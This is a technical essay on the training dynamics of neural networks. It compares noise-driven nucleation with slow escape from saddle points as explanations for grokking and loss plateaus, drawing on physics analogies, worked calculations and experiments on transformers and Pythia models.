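Confirming that a transition is first-order doesn't show how the system gets from one state to the other. If a network's transition starts only when a nucleus forms by chance, we can make predictions about how long this takes across runs, how the waiting time depends on the noise, and what happens to partly formed structures.

### How a crystal nucleus forms

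Classical nucleation theory describes a spherical cluster of the new phase, with radius r. Each unit of its volume lowers the free energy by Δg, because the new phase is the favoured one. Each unit of its surface raises the free energy by γ, because molecules at the boundary fit neither phase well. The cluster therefore changes the free energy by

ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³Δg.

The surface term is larger than the volume term when r is small, and smaller when r is large. The slope of the free energy, 8πrγ − 4πr²Δg, is zero at the critical radius r* = 2γ/Δg. Substituting r* into the formula gives the barrier height, 16πγ³/(3Δg²). A cluster smaller than r* lowers its free energy by losing molecules, and a larger one does so by gaining them.

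The chance that a fluctuation reaches the critical size is proportional to exp(−barrier/kT), where Boltzmann's constant k converts the temperature T into energy. At −10 °C, ice has a free energy about 220 joules per mole below that of water, or 11 million joules per cubic metre. If the surface between them has an energy of 0.03 joules per square metre, the critical radius is about 5 nanometres and the barrier is about 1,000 kT, so the chance is effectively zero. At −40 °C, the free energy difference is four times as large, the critical radius is 1.3 nanometres and the barrier is about 70 kT.

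The nucleation rate is the number of sites, times the attempts per second at each site, times the exponential factor. The factor exp(−70) is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, but a cubic centimetre of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules. If each molecule were the site of a billion attempts per second, about a dozen clusters would pass the critical size every second. A larger sample freezes sooner because it has more sites, and a small change in the barrier changes the wait enormously because the barrier is in the exponent.

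### Three tests for a training run

If the chance of escape is the same at every step, the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. With a mean of 10,000 steps, a tenth of the runs escape within about 1,050 steps and a tenth take more than 23,000. A run that has not escaped after 20,000 steps will take another 10,000 on average. If every run instead moves down the same gentle slope, the standard deviation is a small fraction of the mean. For exponential waiting times, the estimated ratio of standard deviation to mean is 1 ± 0.3 with ten runs and 1 ± 0.14 with 50.

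Several things can distort the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, including the time a run takes to reach the trap. Suppose every run takes 20,000 steps to get there and then waits for an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 5,000 steps. The standard deviation of the total is only 20% of its mean, even though each escape is a chance event. Researchers therefore need to subtract the first 20,000 steps before calculating the ratio.

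Measured waiting times also depend on the accuracy threshold that defines arrival. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) recorded when each of 29 seeds first reached 99% validation accuracy. Twenty seeds took between 2,340 and 4,760 steps, and the other nine took between 5,700 and 46,880. With a 95% threshold, the nine no longer formed a separate slow group, because their accuracy had risen and then oscillated just below 99%.

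A wide spread also doesn't show that noise caused the escape, because different seeds usually mean different starting weights, and some starting weights may lead to an earlier escape. This problem affects the scattered arrival times that Baherwani and colleagues found in the Pythia models. A researcher can isolate the noise by copying one network on the plateau and continuing to train the copies with different data orders.

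The second test varies the noise. In the Arrhenius formula, the mean wait is τ = τ₀ exp(ΔE/T), where ΔE is the height of the escape barrier and τ₀ is a constant. If the effective temperature T is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B, then log τ increases linearly with B/η. For example, if raising B/η from 1,000 to 2,000 triples the wait, raising B/η to 3,000 triples the wait again. It is best to vary B and keep η fixed, because a lower learning rate slows almost any process, with or without a barrier.

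The third test looks for a critical size. A researcher would give networks different amounts of a circuit, perhaps by transplanting part of it from a trained network, and continue training each network many times on the same data mixture. Small pieces should usually dissolve, large pieces should usually grow, and pieces of the critical size should do each about half the time.

A claim of nucleation needs all three. A random search across a perfectly flat plateau also produces exponentially distributed waiting times, but a partial structure there does not tend to shrink. A ridge between two valleys produces a threshold even without noise to carry a network across it.

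### Escape from a trap built on purpose

Ersoy and Wiesner ran the second test in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer linear network with 170 weights on data containing two patterns, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The network's rank is the number of patterns it has learned. To trap the network at a lower rank, they used the hysteresis in weight decay. They first trained it with enough weight decay to remove one or both patterns, then reduced the weight decay to a level at which keeping both gave the lowest loss.

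| Starting point | Time until the network had learned both patterns |
|---|---|
| Random weights | About 10 epochs |
| Rank-1 trap (one pattern) | About 5,500 epochs |
| Zero state (no patterns) | More than 10,000 epochs, of which over 7,000 went on the first pattern |

All three cases used a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64. An epoch is one pass through 512 examples, or eight steps.

They then measured the mean escape time from the rank-1 trap at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with 50 seeds at each. The logarithm of this time was nearly linear in B/η (R² = 0.991), and the slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05.

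This shows that a network can be stuck in a state for a long time, but networks that started from random weights were not trapped. The trap is also different from the memorised state that precedes grokking in a transformer. To explain grokking this way, researchers would also have to show that normal training leads into such a trap.

The straight line is weaker evidence of a barrier than its R² suggests. Only the learning rate changed, while the batch size stayed at 64. If there were no barrier and the wait doubled whenever the learning rate halved, a straight line fitted at the same five learning rates would still have an R² of 0.91. The measured fit is clearly better than that, but varying the batch size would be a much stricter test. Ersoy and Wiesner reported only the mean times, although with 50 seeds they could have checked whether the waits were exponentially distributed.

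The fitted barrier is also about 50 times the 0.003 that they calculated along the easiest path. They attribute the gap to the network's 169 other directions. But in their formula, the correction for those directions is proportional to the temperature, so dividing it by the temperature leaves a constant, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. A pass that is broad in the other directions should also make escape quicker, not slower.

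The temperature estimate may be responsible instead. It uses the total noise in all directions, but only noise along the escape path helps the network cross the barrier. Overestimating the temperature would inflate the barrier by the same factor. The figure of 0.003 is also uncertain. The paper's formulas for the loss and its slope have penalty terms that differ by a factor of three, and the stated position of the pass satisfies neither formula.

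Ersoy and Wiesner also produced a more familiar grokking curve by starting a network in the rank-1 state and training it on only 25 examples with very little weight decay. The test error stayed well above the training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply. The stated batch size was again 64, so unless the batches contained repeats, every step used all 25 examples and there was no mini-batch noise to cause an escape.

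### An alternative to the Arrhenius formula

The Arrhenius formula assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. For squared-error loss, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, found that the variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the loss itself. The noise therefore fades as a network approaches the bottom of a deep valley. By rescaling time, they turned the problem into one with constant noise in which log L takes the place of the loss L. The wait then depends on the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the bottom, not on the difference:

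τ ∝ (L_pass/L_bottom)^(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2).

Here h is the curvature at the valley's bottom along the escape path, and n is the number of strongly curved directions. Suppose one valley has a loss of 0.01 at the bottom and 0.02 at the pass. A second has a loss of 0.10 at the bottom and 0.11 at the pass. Both barriers are 0.01 high, so the Arrhenius formula with a fixed temperature gives them the same exponential factor. If B/(ηh) is 20 and n is 2, the power law gives a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, for the first valley and 1.1²⁰, or about 7, for the second.

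Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd. After training had settled at a loss of about 0.035, they changed the learning rate and recorded how long the loss took to rise to various multiples of that loss. Over 100 runs per setting, the times followed the predicted power law with n = 9, close to their independent estimate of about ten. The experiment measured only climbs up the side of one valley, not crossings into another. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) had already found, in a two-dimensional example, that noise that grew with the loss could reproduce how often SGD escaped, while constant noise could not.

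In both formulas, the logarithm of the wait is linear in B/η, so the plot by Ersoy and Wiesner can't distinguish between them. One test would be to raise the loss at the bottom and at the pass by the same amount, for example by adding random errors to the training answers. Networks would then escape much sooner under the power law, while the wait would stay the same under the Arrhenius formula with a fixed temperature.

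The power law also makes it harder to explain grokking as nucleation. A network that has memorised its training set has a training loss near zero, so it has very little of the mini-batch noise that is supposed to help it leave that state.

### Waiting times in networks that grok

Kataria used the whole training set at every step, which eliminates mini-batch noise. Of the 356 completed runs, 297 still generalised within 150,000 steps, so grokking does not require that noise. The waits were also far too regular to be exponential. When Kataria repeated ten configurations with five seeds each, the standard deviation was typically 8% of the mean and at most 18%.

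These results rule out noise as a general requirement for grokking, at least in networks with two hidden layers learning modular arithmetic. They do not show how the same networks would behave with small batches. Kataria also fitted a single waiting-time distribution to all the runs, allowing for their different settings, and its standard deviation was about 72% of its mean. Most of that spread must come from differences between configurations, since runs of the same configuration varied so little, so the figure is not evidence that the waits were close to exponential.

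The effect of the learning rate also looks more like slow movement than escape over a barrier. In Kataria's fit, the time to generalise was proportional to η^(−0.50), so a learning rate 30 times higher shortened it by a factor of about 5.5. In one set of runs in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), the average time rose from 1,650 steps at a learning rate of 0.003 to 68,000 at 0.00003, a 41-fold increase for a 100-fold reduction in learning rate. A network travelling a fixed distance at a speed proportional to its learning rate would take 100 times as long, so these results leave no additional exponential slowdown to explain. However, this comparison is based on two runs at the higher rate and one at the lower.

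Weight decay could supply the steady movement. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that networks left the grokking plateau after 8,900 steps with a weight decay of 1.0 and after about 147,000 steps with 0.1. With no weight decay, none of three seeds left it within 50,000 steps. The simplest explanation is that weaker weight decay moves the network more slowly, although a barrier that grows as weight decay falls could produce the same pattern. According to *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, a formula based on steady exponential contraction predicted the delay in a one-layer transformer with an average error of 17.7%, across settings where the delay varied 41-fold.

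### What would count as a nucleus?

A crystal has a surface because molecules interact mainly with their neighbours, and those at the edge have fewer neighbours of their own phase. In a fully connected layer, every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, so there is no distance between units and no edge. The formula for the critical radius doesn't apply there, because it requires a surface energy that grows more slowly than the energy gained in the interior.

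In a network, a nucleus could instead be a few neurons that have already specialised, like the droplets in the theory of Rubin and colleagues. It could also be a region of inputs, such as part of an addition table, on which the network already uses the general rule. The boundary would then consist of the inputs where the general rule and the memorised answers conflict. Either idea could be made precise, but a researcher would have to state what the nucleus is made of, measure its size, and show that the penalty and the benefit of forming it grow at different rates as it gets larger.

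The lack of neighbours also changes how the predicted wait depends on size. In a magnet where every atom interacts equally with every other, no small region can flip on its own, so the whole magnet has to cross the barrier together. If the barrier is 4/27 per unit, as in the first-order example near the beginning, the barrier for N units is 4N/27. At a temperature of 1, this barrier multiplies the wait by about 1,650 for 50 units and 2.7 million for 100. In a crystal, by contrast, the barrier depends only on the critical cluster, and doubling the sample halves the wait because it doubles the number of places where a nucleus can form.

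Networks do not seem to behave like the fully connected magnet. In Kataria's experiments, doubling the width shortened the time to generalise by a factor of about 1.2. In Dong's small transformers, the time was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attention heads in the hardest settings, but did not depend on the number of heads in easy ones. Independent nucleation sites would produce the same inverse relation. But the magnet's prediction applies to networks only if the barrier grows relative to the noise as width increases. The loss is an average over examples and does not automatically grow with the number of weights, so whether this happens depends on how the learning rate and starting weights change with width.

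Dong did find a threshold below which structures dissolve, but it was in the makeup of the training data. A Pythia model with 70 million weights never learned to copy repeated text in 12 attempts when such text made up 26% or less of its training data, but learned to in four of five attempts at 28%. In a smaller network, Dong first let a circuit form and then reduced the share of examples that required it. The circuit survived in all eight runs when that share was cut to 2%, in five at 0.5%, in two at 0.1% and in none at zero.

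This resembles the way a vapour must be supersaturated before droplets can grow. Below saturation, even a large droplet evaporates. Critical size is a separate matter, which concerns whether small pieces of a circuit decay and large ones grow when the data stay the same.

Dong also found that a threshold appeared only when the filler competing with the task always had something left for the network to learn. Random filler produced no threshold, because it contained nothing to learn and so did not pull the weights in another direction.

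### Circuits whose parts must agree

The nucleation argument can also work without a surface. A circuit that spans two layers works only if the second part reads from the directions the first part writes to. Many directions would work equally well, just as a crystal can have any orientation, but both parts must use the same ones. In 512 dimensions, the chance that two random directions have an absolute cosine similarity above 0.5 is roughly 1 in 10³³. Very few weight settings contain a matching pair, so the network faces an entropic barrier, meaning that training must reach a rare arrangement even if the loss never has to rise along the way.

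Gradients can guide the two parts towards each other, but this calculation treats learning as blind search. Suppose the first part writes in direction u, the second reads in direction v, and the loss is ½(1 − u·v)². The gradient with respect to v lies along u, so each step turns v towards u, and likewise u towards v. If both have length 0.1 and start at right angles, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises u·v from 0 to about 0.002, and it keeps growing without needing a lucky fluctuation. The odds of a random match matter only if a slight match does not reduce the loss.

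Parity tasks have this property. The parity of three random bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd, and knowing any two of the bits gives no information about it. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to compute the parity of subsets of the input bits, varying the size of the subset. The networks could always learn the parity of very few bits or nearly all of them, but intermediate numbers became harder as the input grew, and with 32 input bits some became unlearnable. This fits the number of possible subsets, since there are 32 ways to choose one bit out of 32 and one way to choose them all, but about 600 million ways to choose 16. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct bits in a task with three relevant bits out of 16, the network learned almost immediately.

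Dong reports the best evidence for exponential waits in tasks that require several parts at once. In easy settings, the standard deviation of the waiting time over 60 seeds was about 7% of the mean. In the two hardest, it was about 90% of the mean after subtracting a fixed delay. However, the networks in those two settings used a shortcut with two parts instead of the three Dong intended. The waiting times are still informative, but they do not measure how hard it is to assemble three parts.

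A second experiment used a parity task without that shortcut. Dong trained networks to have some of a circuit's parts, then timed how long they took to acquire the rest. When three parts were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. These figures are uncertain because each setting had only 8 to 16 seeds, but the wait seems to depend on how many parts are missing, not on the size of the finished circuit.

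Once a crystal passes its critical size, each added molecule makes it more stable, but these circuits provide no benefit until the last part is in place. The nucleus would therefore be the entire circuit, with no growth stage, so "rare joint event" describes this process better than "nucleation".

It is less clear that circuits in language models work this way. In Pythia models, Dong removed one necessary attention head at a time, and a median of 17% of the ability remained. Dong takes this as evidence that an incomplete circuit gives no partial benefit. But the two-part example above would also lose all its ability if either u or v were set to zero, even though gradient descent builds it steadily. Removing a part from a finished circuit can show that the circuit needs that part, but it doesn't show that the network had to acquire it by chance.

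The effect of batch size in these models is also evidence against a simple Arrhenius escape. Dong found that the time to learn copying scaled as batch size to the power of about −0.33. An eightfold increase in batch size therefore only about halved the time, whereas it would change the exponent in the Arrhenius formula eightfold.

### Warm-up and annealing

Developers of large models usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) and lower it towards the end. The LessWrong post that compares training with a precipitation reaction offers an explanation of this schedule based on nucleation. Chemists may start a reaction at a low temperature because heat would break up the first small nuclei, then raise the temperature to speed up growth, then cool the product to fix its structure. On this account, a low initial learning rate protects the first fragile features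 from noise.

Warm-up has two simpler explanations, the first of which is curvature. In a valley with curvature h, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is 50, a learning rate of 0.01 halves the distance at every step, but a rate of 0.05 multiplies it by −1.5, so the weights overshoot further each time. If curvature is high at first and then falls, a low initial rate is necessary for stability, regardless of the noise.

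The other explanation applies to Adam, which takes its largest noise-driven steps at the start of training, when it has the least information. At the first step, it estimates a slope's typical size from that slope alone, so every weight moves by the full learning rate, even if its slope is pure noise. Later, with the common averaging setting of 0.9, averaging over recent steps reduces the typical movement of such a weight to about 0.23 of the learning rate.

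A developer could test these accounts by starting at the full learning rate with very large batches, then shrinking the batches so that η/B rises as it does in warm-up. This should work as well as warm-up if warm-up helps by protecting training from noise, but training should still become unstable if the problem is curvature or Adam's early estimates. The linear scaling rule already fails above a critical learning rate even though η/B stays the same, which favours the curvature explanation. Warm-up is therefore poor evidence for nucleation at present.

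Lowering the learning rate at the end of training is just as ambiguous. Even in a single valley, noise keeps the average loss above the minimum by about T/2 per curved direction, so cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten removes nine-tenths of that excess without any change in structure. If the loss quickly returns to its old value when the developer raises the learning rate again, it probably fell only because there was less jitter.

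Adding noise is a more direct way to look for a barrier. Dong added random noise of equal strength to all the weights of small transformers. In a task that needed two parts, the networks learned fastest with no added noise. In a task designed to need three, a moderate amount of noise shortened the wait by 23–41%, and larger amounts lengthened it again. If there were a barrier, we would expect noise to speed up learning, so this is evidence for one in the harder task.

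The same noise could also destroy circuits that had already formed. In Pythia models, heads that find an earlier copy of the current text failed at a noise level between a fifth and a sixth of the level that destroyed the simpler heads they depend on. Dong held 16 networks at a high noise level and then switched the noise off, but none recovered the ability to learn the circuit. The noise had inflated their weights by a factor of 5 to 24. In a further test, all six networks recovered after Dong rescaled their attention weights to normal values. Heating a network with noise therefore isn't a reversible way to loosen its structure, although the comparison with annealing might suggest that it is.

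### Warm-starting

Dropping a small crystal into supercooled water removes the wait for a nucleus to form. The equivalent for a network is warm-starting, or starting from weights trained on a related task. If the analogy holds, this should help whenever those weights already contain part of the circuit the new task needs, and Dong's experiment with partly built parity circuits supports this.

But earlier training can also hinder later learning. In another of Dong's small networks, 1,000 steps on background tasks reduced the median time to learn a new task from 2,850 steps to 1,500, while 16,000 steps increased it to 14,500. In the 70-million-weight Pythia model, 600 steps of training on plain text increased the time to learn copying from about 500 steps to 1,100. After 3,600 steps on plain text, the model did not learn copying within another 4,400 steps. Validation loss, the usual measure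 of progress, fell smoothly during the plain-text training and did not reveal the problem.

Dong attributes the delay to attention heads that had become committed to other patterns. Resetting the weights that determine which positions the heads attend to restored learning in all six networks tested, but resetting the weights that determine what information they pass on did not restore it in any. A better physical comparison for these models would be a liquid that has frozen into a different crystal and must partly melt before the new one can grow.

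## The rival explanation: slow escape from saddle points

One commenter on the crystal posts objected that networks may just be going downhill slowly, and an exact theory supports this for some networks. In this theory, the network starts close to a saddle point, where the slope is zero but the loss falls as the network moves away in at least one direction. The slopes nearby are tiny, so the network moves away slowly at first, then speeds up. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, even though there is no barrier and no chance event.

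### A plateau without a barrier

The simplest case is the two-layer network from the section on transition orders, without weight decay. It multiplies its input by a = w₁w₂, the correct multiplier is s, and the loss is ½(s − a)². When both weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is also zero. From there, the loss falls if the weights grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so this point is a saddle.

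Suppose both weights start at the same small positive value w, which makes a = w². Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at the rate w(s − a), so a changes at the rate

da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. While a is small, its growth is proportional to its size, so it grows exponentially. With s = 1, it is multiplied by about 7.4 in each unit of time. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, give the full solution for a starting value a₀:

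a(t) = s e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀).

With s = 1, the network is halfway to the correct answer at time 3.45 if a starts at 0.001, and at time 6.91 if it starts at 0.000001. The rise from 10% to 90% takes 2.20 in both cases. At a learning rate of 0.001, the network reaches the halfway point after 3,450 or 6,910 steps, and the rise takes 2,200 steps. Starting closer to the saddle lengthens the wait before the rise but not the rise itself, so the change looks more abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

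The loss falls at every moment. In the run that starts at 0.001, the loss drops from 0.499 to 0.405 by time 2.35, while *a* grows a hundredfold. Most of this growth is hard to see on a plot of the loss, but it appears as a nearly straight line on a plot of log *a*.

Chance affects the timing only through the starting weights. If the starting value of *a* varies by up to a factor of ten across seeds, the arrival times vary by up to 1.15 units, however long the wait is. But in nucleation, the spread in arrival times grows in proportion to the average wait.

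Noisy gradients do not necessarily change this. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) studies networks that see each example only once, and derives the average escape time from the same kind of exponential growth out of a plateau.

### Several patterns, learned in order of strength

When the data contain several independent patterns, each can follow its own copy of the equation. The half-way time is ln(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s), so the network learns strong patterns first:

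| Strength s | Half-way time from 0.001 | Half-way time from 0.000001 | 10–90% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 6.21 | 13.12 | 4.39 |

Starting from the smaller value, the network learns 90% of the strongest pattern by time 4.18 but does not learn 10% of the second until time 5.81. The loss plateaus in between. Starting from the larger value, the network learns 10% of the second pattern slightly before it learns 90% of the strongest, so the two drops in the loss overlap. The same data and network can therefore produce a stepped or a fairly smooth loss curve, depending on the size of the starting weights.

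During each plateau, the network is near a different saddle, where it has learned some patterns and its weights for the others are still almost zero. Researchers call the movement between these saddles saddle-to-saddle learning. Saxe and colleagues point out that these linear networks have no local minimum worse than the best solution, so there is nowhere to get permanently stuck. They also trained a nonlinear network on the same task and found similar learning curves, although they expected the match to depend on the task.

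In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) found that training in very wide linear networks starts near a saddle if the variance of the initial weights shrinks faster than 1/width, and near a best solution if it shrinks more slowly. Common initialisation schemes use a variance close to 1/width, so we can't assume that an ordinary network starts near a saddle. Jacot and colleagues conjectured that training moves from saddle to saddle throughout, and proved a theorem about the path between the first two. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has established the full sequence for deeper nonlinear networks.

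The patterns a network will learn can also be determined before its loss falls. Suppose two patterns in the data have strengths 2 and 1, and the network's learned strength for each starts at 0.000001. By time 2, the first learned strength is 55 times the second, but the loss has fallen by only 0.2%. *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) calls this silent alignment and measures it with the network's kernel, which describes how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In networks trained on images, the kernel's alignment with the correct answers rose early and levelled off before the loss decreased. The effect was stronger when the images had first been whitened, which removes correlations between pixels and gives every direction in the data the same variance.

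### More small layers mean longer waits

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extends the theory to networks with smooth nonlinear units. The weights in r layers, the first ones in the network, start at a small scale ε, and the other layers start at an ordinary scale. With one small layer, the escape time doesn't depend on ε. With two, it grows as log(1/ε), as in the example above. With three or more, it grows as ε^(−(r − 2)), so making the small weights ten times smaller multiplies the escape time by 10 for three small layers and by 100 for four. The total number of layers affects only the constants.

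We can see where this comes from by multiplying r equal weights w, one per layer. While the weights are small, each grows at the rate s × w^(r − 1), which is proportional to w for two layers and to w² for three. With three layers, the curvature at w = 0 is also zero in every direction. Huang and Deng note that saddles with no direction of negative curvature can be harder for gradient descent to escape.

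Rawal and DeWeese's result requires the correct answers to have some linear correlation with the inputs, and the wait is inversely proportional to the strength of that correlation. If a deep nonlinear network has a single output, all the features in the target leave the first saddle together, so the network doesn't have to produce the staircase of the linear example.

Weight decay can turn the saddle into a local minimum. In the three-layer network from the earlier section, with one weight per layer, each weight changes at the rate w(sw − β/3) while it is small, where β is the strength of the weight decay. With s = 0.8 and β = 0.1, weights that start above about 0.042 grow without any noise, while smaller ones shrink to zero and can escape only with noise. The same network with the same settings can therefore show either slow growth without noise or noise-driven escape, depending on its starting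 weights.

Nucleation and slow escape both involve saddles, because the lowest pass over a barrier is also a saddle. In nucleation, noise has to carry the network up to the pass, whereas in slow escape the network starts beside a saddle and only has to go down. Ersoy and colleagues argue that saddles govern the transitions in their digit classifiers, and they mean barrier passes, which appear as weight decay increases. The transitions stayed in the same places when they raised the learning rate tenfold, but this concerns where the passes are, not how long a network would take to cross one.

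### Parity: blind search or hidden progress?

Parity looks like a task that networks would learn by blind search, since knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't help. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained many kinds of network to compute the parity of k relevant bits out of n, usually with fresh random examples at every step. With up to 30 bits, two to four of them relevant, most kinds of network stayed near chance for a long time and then learned abruptly.

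Several observations did not fit a random search:

- In a million trials, no network learned much sooner than the median. In a random search, success is more likely on the first try than on any later one.
- Networks with the same starting weights but different random examples learned at similar times, while different starting weights gave very different times.
- Making the network wider eventually stopped helping. If each part of the network searched independently, doubling the number of parts would halve the wait.

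The second observation is the most informative. A fixed delay followed by a random wait would also produce no early successes, and Dong found this pattern in the hardest tasks described in the previous section. But if the random wait came from mini-batch noise, changing the examples would have changed the arrival times much more than it did.

Gradient descent can do better than guessing because a neuron responds to all the bits at once. Barak and colleagues analyse a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, with each bit coded as 1 or −1. For 21 bits, four of them relevant, their formulas give an average slope at the first step of size 0.0046 for each relevant weight and 0.0008 for each of the others. The slope from a single example varies by about 0.7, so averaging over roughly 34,000 examples is needed to reduce the noise to the size of this difference.

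They also proved that a plateau can occur without noise, using a simplified network whose output is a product of k sums, each containing one relevant bit. With three or more relevant bits and many inputs, the error stays above 49% for almost the entire run. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. If these weights all equal w, the rate is w^(k − 1), the same as for k small layers.

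In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually while the error stayed flat. Networks trained on random answers showed no such growth. Later theory connected parity to saddles more directly. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites 2023 work describing how a network learns features one after another by moving between saddles.

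### Grokking in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked for hidden progress in a transformer that groks. They first found that the trained network adds numbers by representing each one as an angle on a circle and adding the angles with trigonometric identities. It uses several such circles, each with its own frequency.

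Nanda and colleagues knew the finished circuit, so they could measure how much of it existed earlier in training. They found that the network first memorised its training answers, then gradually built the general circuit while test accuracy was still poor, and finally removed the memorised part, so the jump in accuracy came late in a continuous process.

This is strong evidence that the circuit didn't form suddenly after a long wait, but it doesn't show that the network was escaping a saddle. *Feature Lottery?* describes the grokking plateau as a saddle, but the saddle it calculates is in a separate statistical model fitted to the network's internal signals, not in the network's training loss. That model reached its point of instability within 60 steps in every run, including runs that never generalised.

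The paper's measurements of waiting times are more useful. Its networks trained on all their examples at every step, so there was no mini-batch noise. Across six strengths of weight decay, the wait was roughly proportional to weight decay raised to the power −1.23. This power law fitted much better than an exponential formula in which weight decay steadily lowers a barrier, but it is less accurate than the paper suggests, since its prediction is 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2. The runs without weight decay lasted 50,000 steps, which is too short to show that those networks would never generalise, because even runs with a weight decay of 0.2 took about 88,000.

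A steady drift caused by weight decay explains grokking better than escape from a saddle near zero weights. The saddle theory predicts that smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau. In *Omnigrok*, unusually large starting weights produced the delay, which makes sense if weight decay has to shrink them before the network can generalize. The commenter may be right that grokking networks are going downhill throughout, but the slow part appears to be a long gentle slope rather than a saddle.

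### Loss plateaus in transformers

Transformers can also have plateaus without memorising anything. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and add each to the one before it, modulo 17. The first output was a copy of the first number. They used fresh examples at every step and no weight decay, so neither memorisation nor a drift caused by weight decay could explain the plateau.

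The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss then stayed high. The share of attention going to the relevant numbers rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss was hardly falling, and eventually reached about 0.8. During the plateau, the network's outputs were very repetitive, and its internal signals at different positions were almost parallel.

Gopalani and Hu then changed the attention directly. Multiplying attention to the relevant numbers by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, while multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the attention and embedding weights from a trained one, the other layers learned without a significant plateau. Starting with the other trained layers instead did not help. These interventions are better evidence than the rising curve alone because they show that attention controls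 how long the plateau lasts.

They also found repetitive outputs and nearly parallel signals early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two public families of language models. In the small network, these are side effects of the plateau, so finding them in larger models does not show that attention was the bottleneck there.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) studies saddle-to-saddle learning in a model with several attention heads, on a task where some earlier positions matter more than others. The heads specialise during training, and the paper argues that analysing each head separately would miss this behaviour.

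### Induction heads and the parts they wait for

An induction head lets a transformer continue a repeated sequence. If "Ada Lovelace" occurred earlier in a text and the latest word is "Ada", the head predicts "Lovelace". It usually depends on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it. The induction head finds the position marked "Ada" and copies the token there. Neither head can do this alone, so the ability could easily appear suddenly even if both heads develop gradually.

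*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) separated the parts of an induction circuit by controlling some of the network's internal signals throughout training. The researchers identified three sub-circuits whose interaction produces the sudden drop in loss, and used them to explain why the timing of the drop depends on the data. These findings match the order Hoogland and colleagues saw in their language model, where heads that look at the previous token appeared one stage before induction heads.

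*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer in which three parameters account for the induction head. Under gradient descent without noise, the three always become large in the same order, and in-context learning appears when the last exceeds one half. The time this takes grows roughly as the square of the input length. The ability requires all three parameters together, but the delay before it appears is not random.

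A lucky batch of data is also an unlikely trigger. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples contributed most to induction heads in language models and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing when the researchers replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400–1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential examples from earlier or later, and even when they masked 95% of the examples in that window. This favours steady accumulation, although it doesn't rule out a barrier that ordinary mini-batch noise could cross.

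### How to tell saddle escape from nucleation

The following tests separate the two mechanisms most clearly when a researcher runs them on the same network and task:

| Test | Slow escape from a saddle | Nucleation |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the batch size, keeping the starting weights and learning rate fixed | The wait changes little | The wait grows exponentially with batch size |
| Shrink the starting weights, keeping the noise fixed | The wait gets longer if at least two layers are small | The wait stays the same once the network is in the trap |
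| Train copies of one starting network on different data orders | They learn at similar times | Their waits vary about as much as the average wait |
| Copy a network on the plateau and continue with very large batches | It learns on schedule | It stays stuck for much longer |
| Track an internal measure of the new circuit | It grows steadily and predicts the time left | It fluctuates at a low level, then rises suddenly |

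Noise can also push a network away from a saddle, so a small effect of batch size is not evidence of a barrier. In the two-layer example with s = 1, noise at effective temperature T has about the same effect as adding T to the starting value of a. Even if T is much larger than the true starting value, making the batches 16 times smaller, which raises T 16-fold, shortens the wait by only about 1.4 time units. With a barrier 16 times the original temperature, the same change would shorten the Arrhenius wait by a factor of about 3 million.

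A researcher who varies the initial scale of the weights has to shrink weights whose scale affects the network's output. Many transformers have normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size. Shrinking the weights just before such a layer leaves the network's function unchanged but makes each training step change their direction more. Weight decay should also be off or very weak, since smaller starting weights could otherwise fall into a trap like the one in the three-layer example.

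Comparing the spread of waiting times requires the same precautions as the nucleation tests. The copies must start from the same weights, and each wait must be measured from the start of the plateau.

It helps to continue training some copies with large batches and others with the original batch size as a comparison. If the data set is small enough, the large-batch copies can use all of it at every step, which removes mini-batch noise completely. The learning rate should stay the same.

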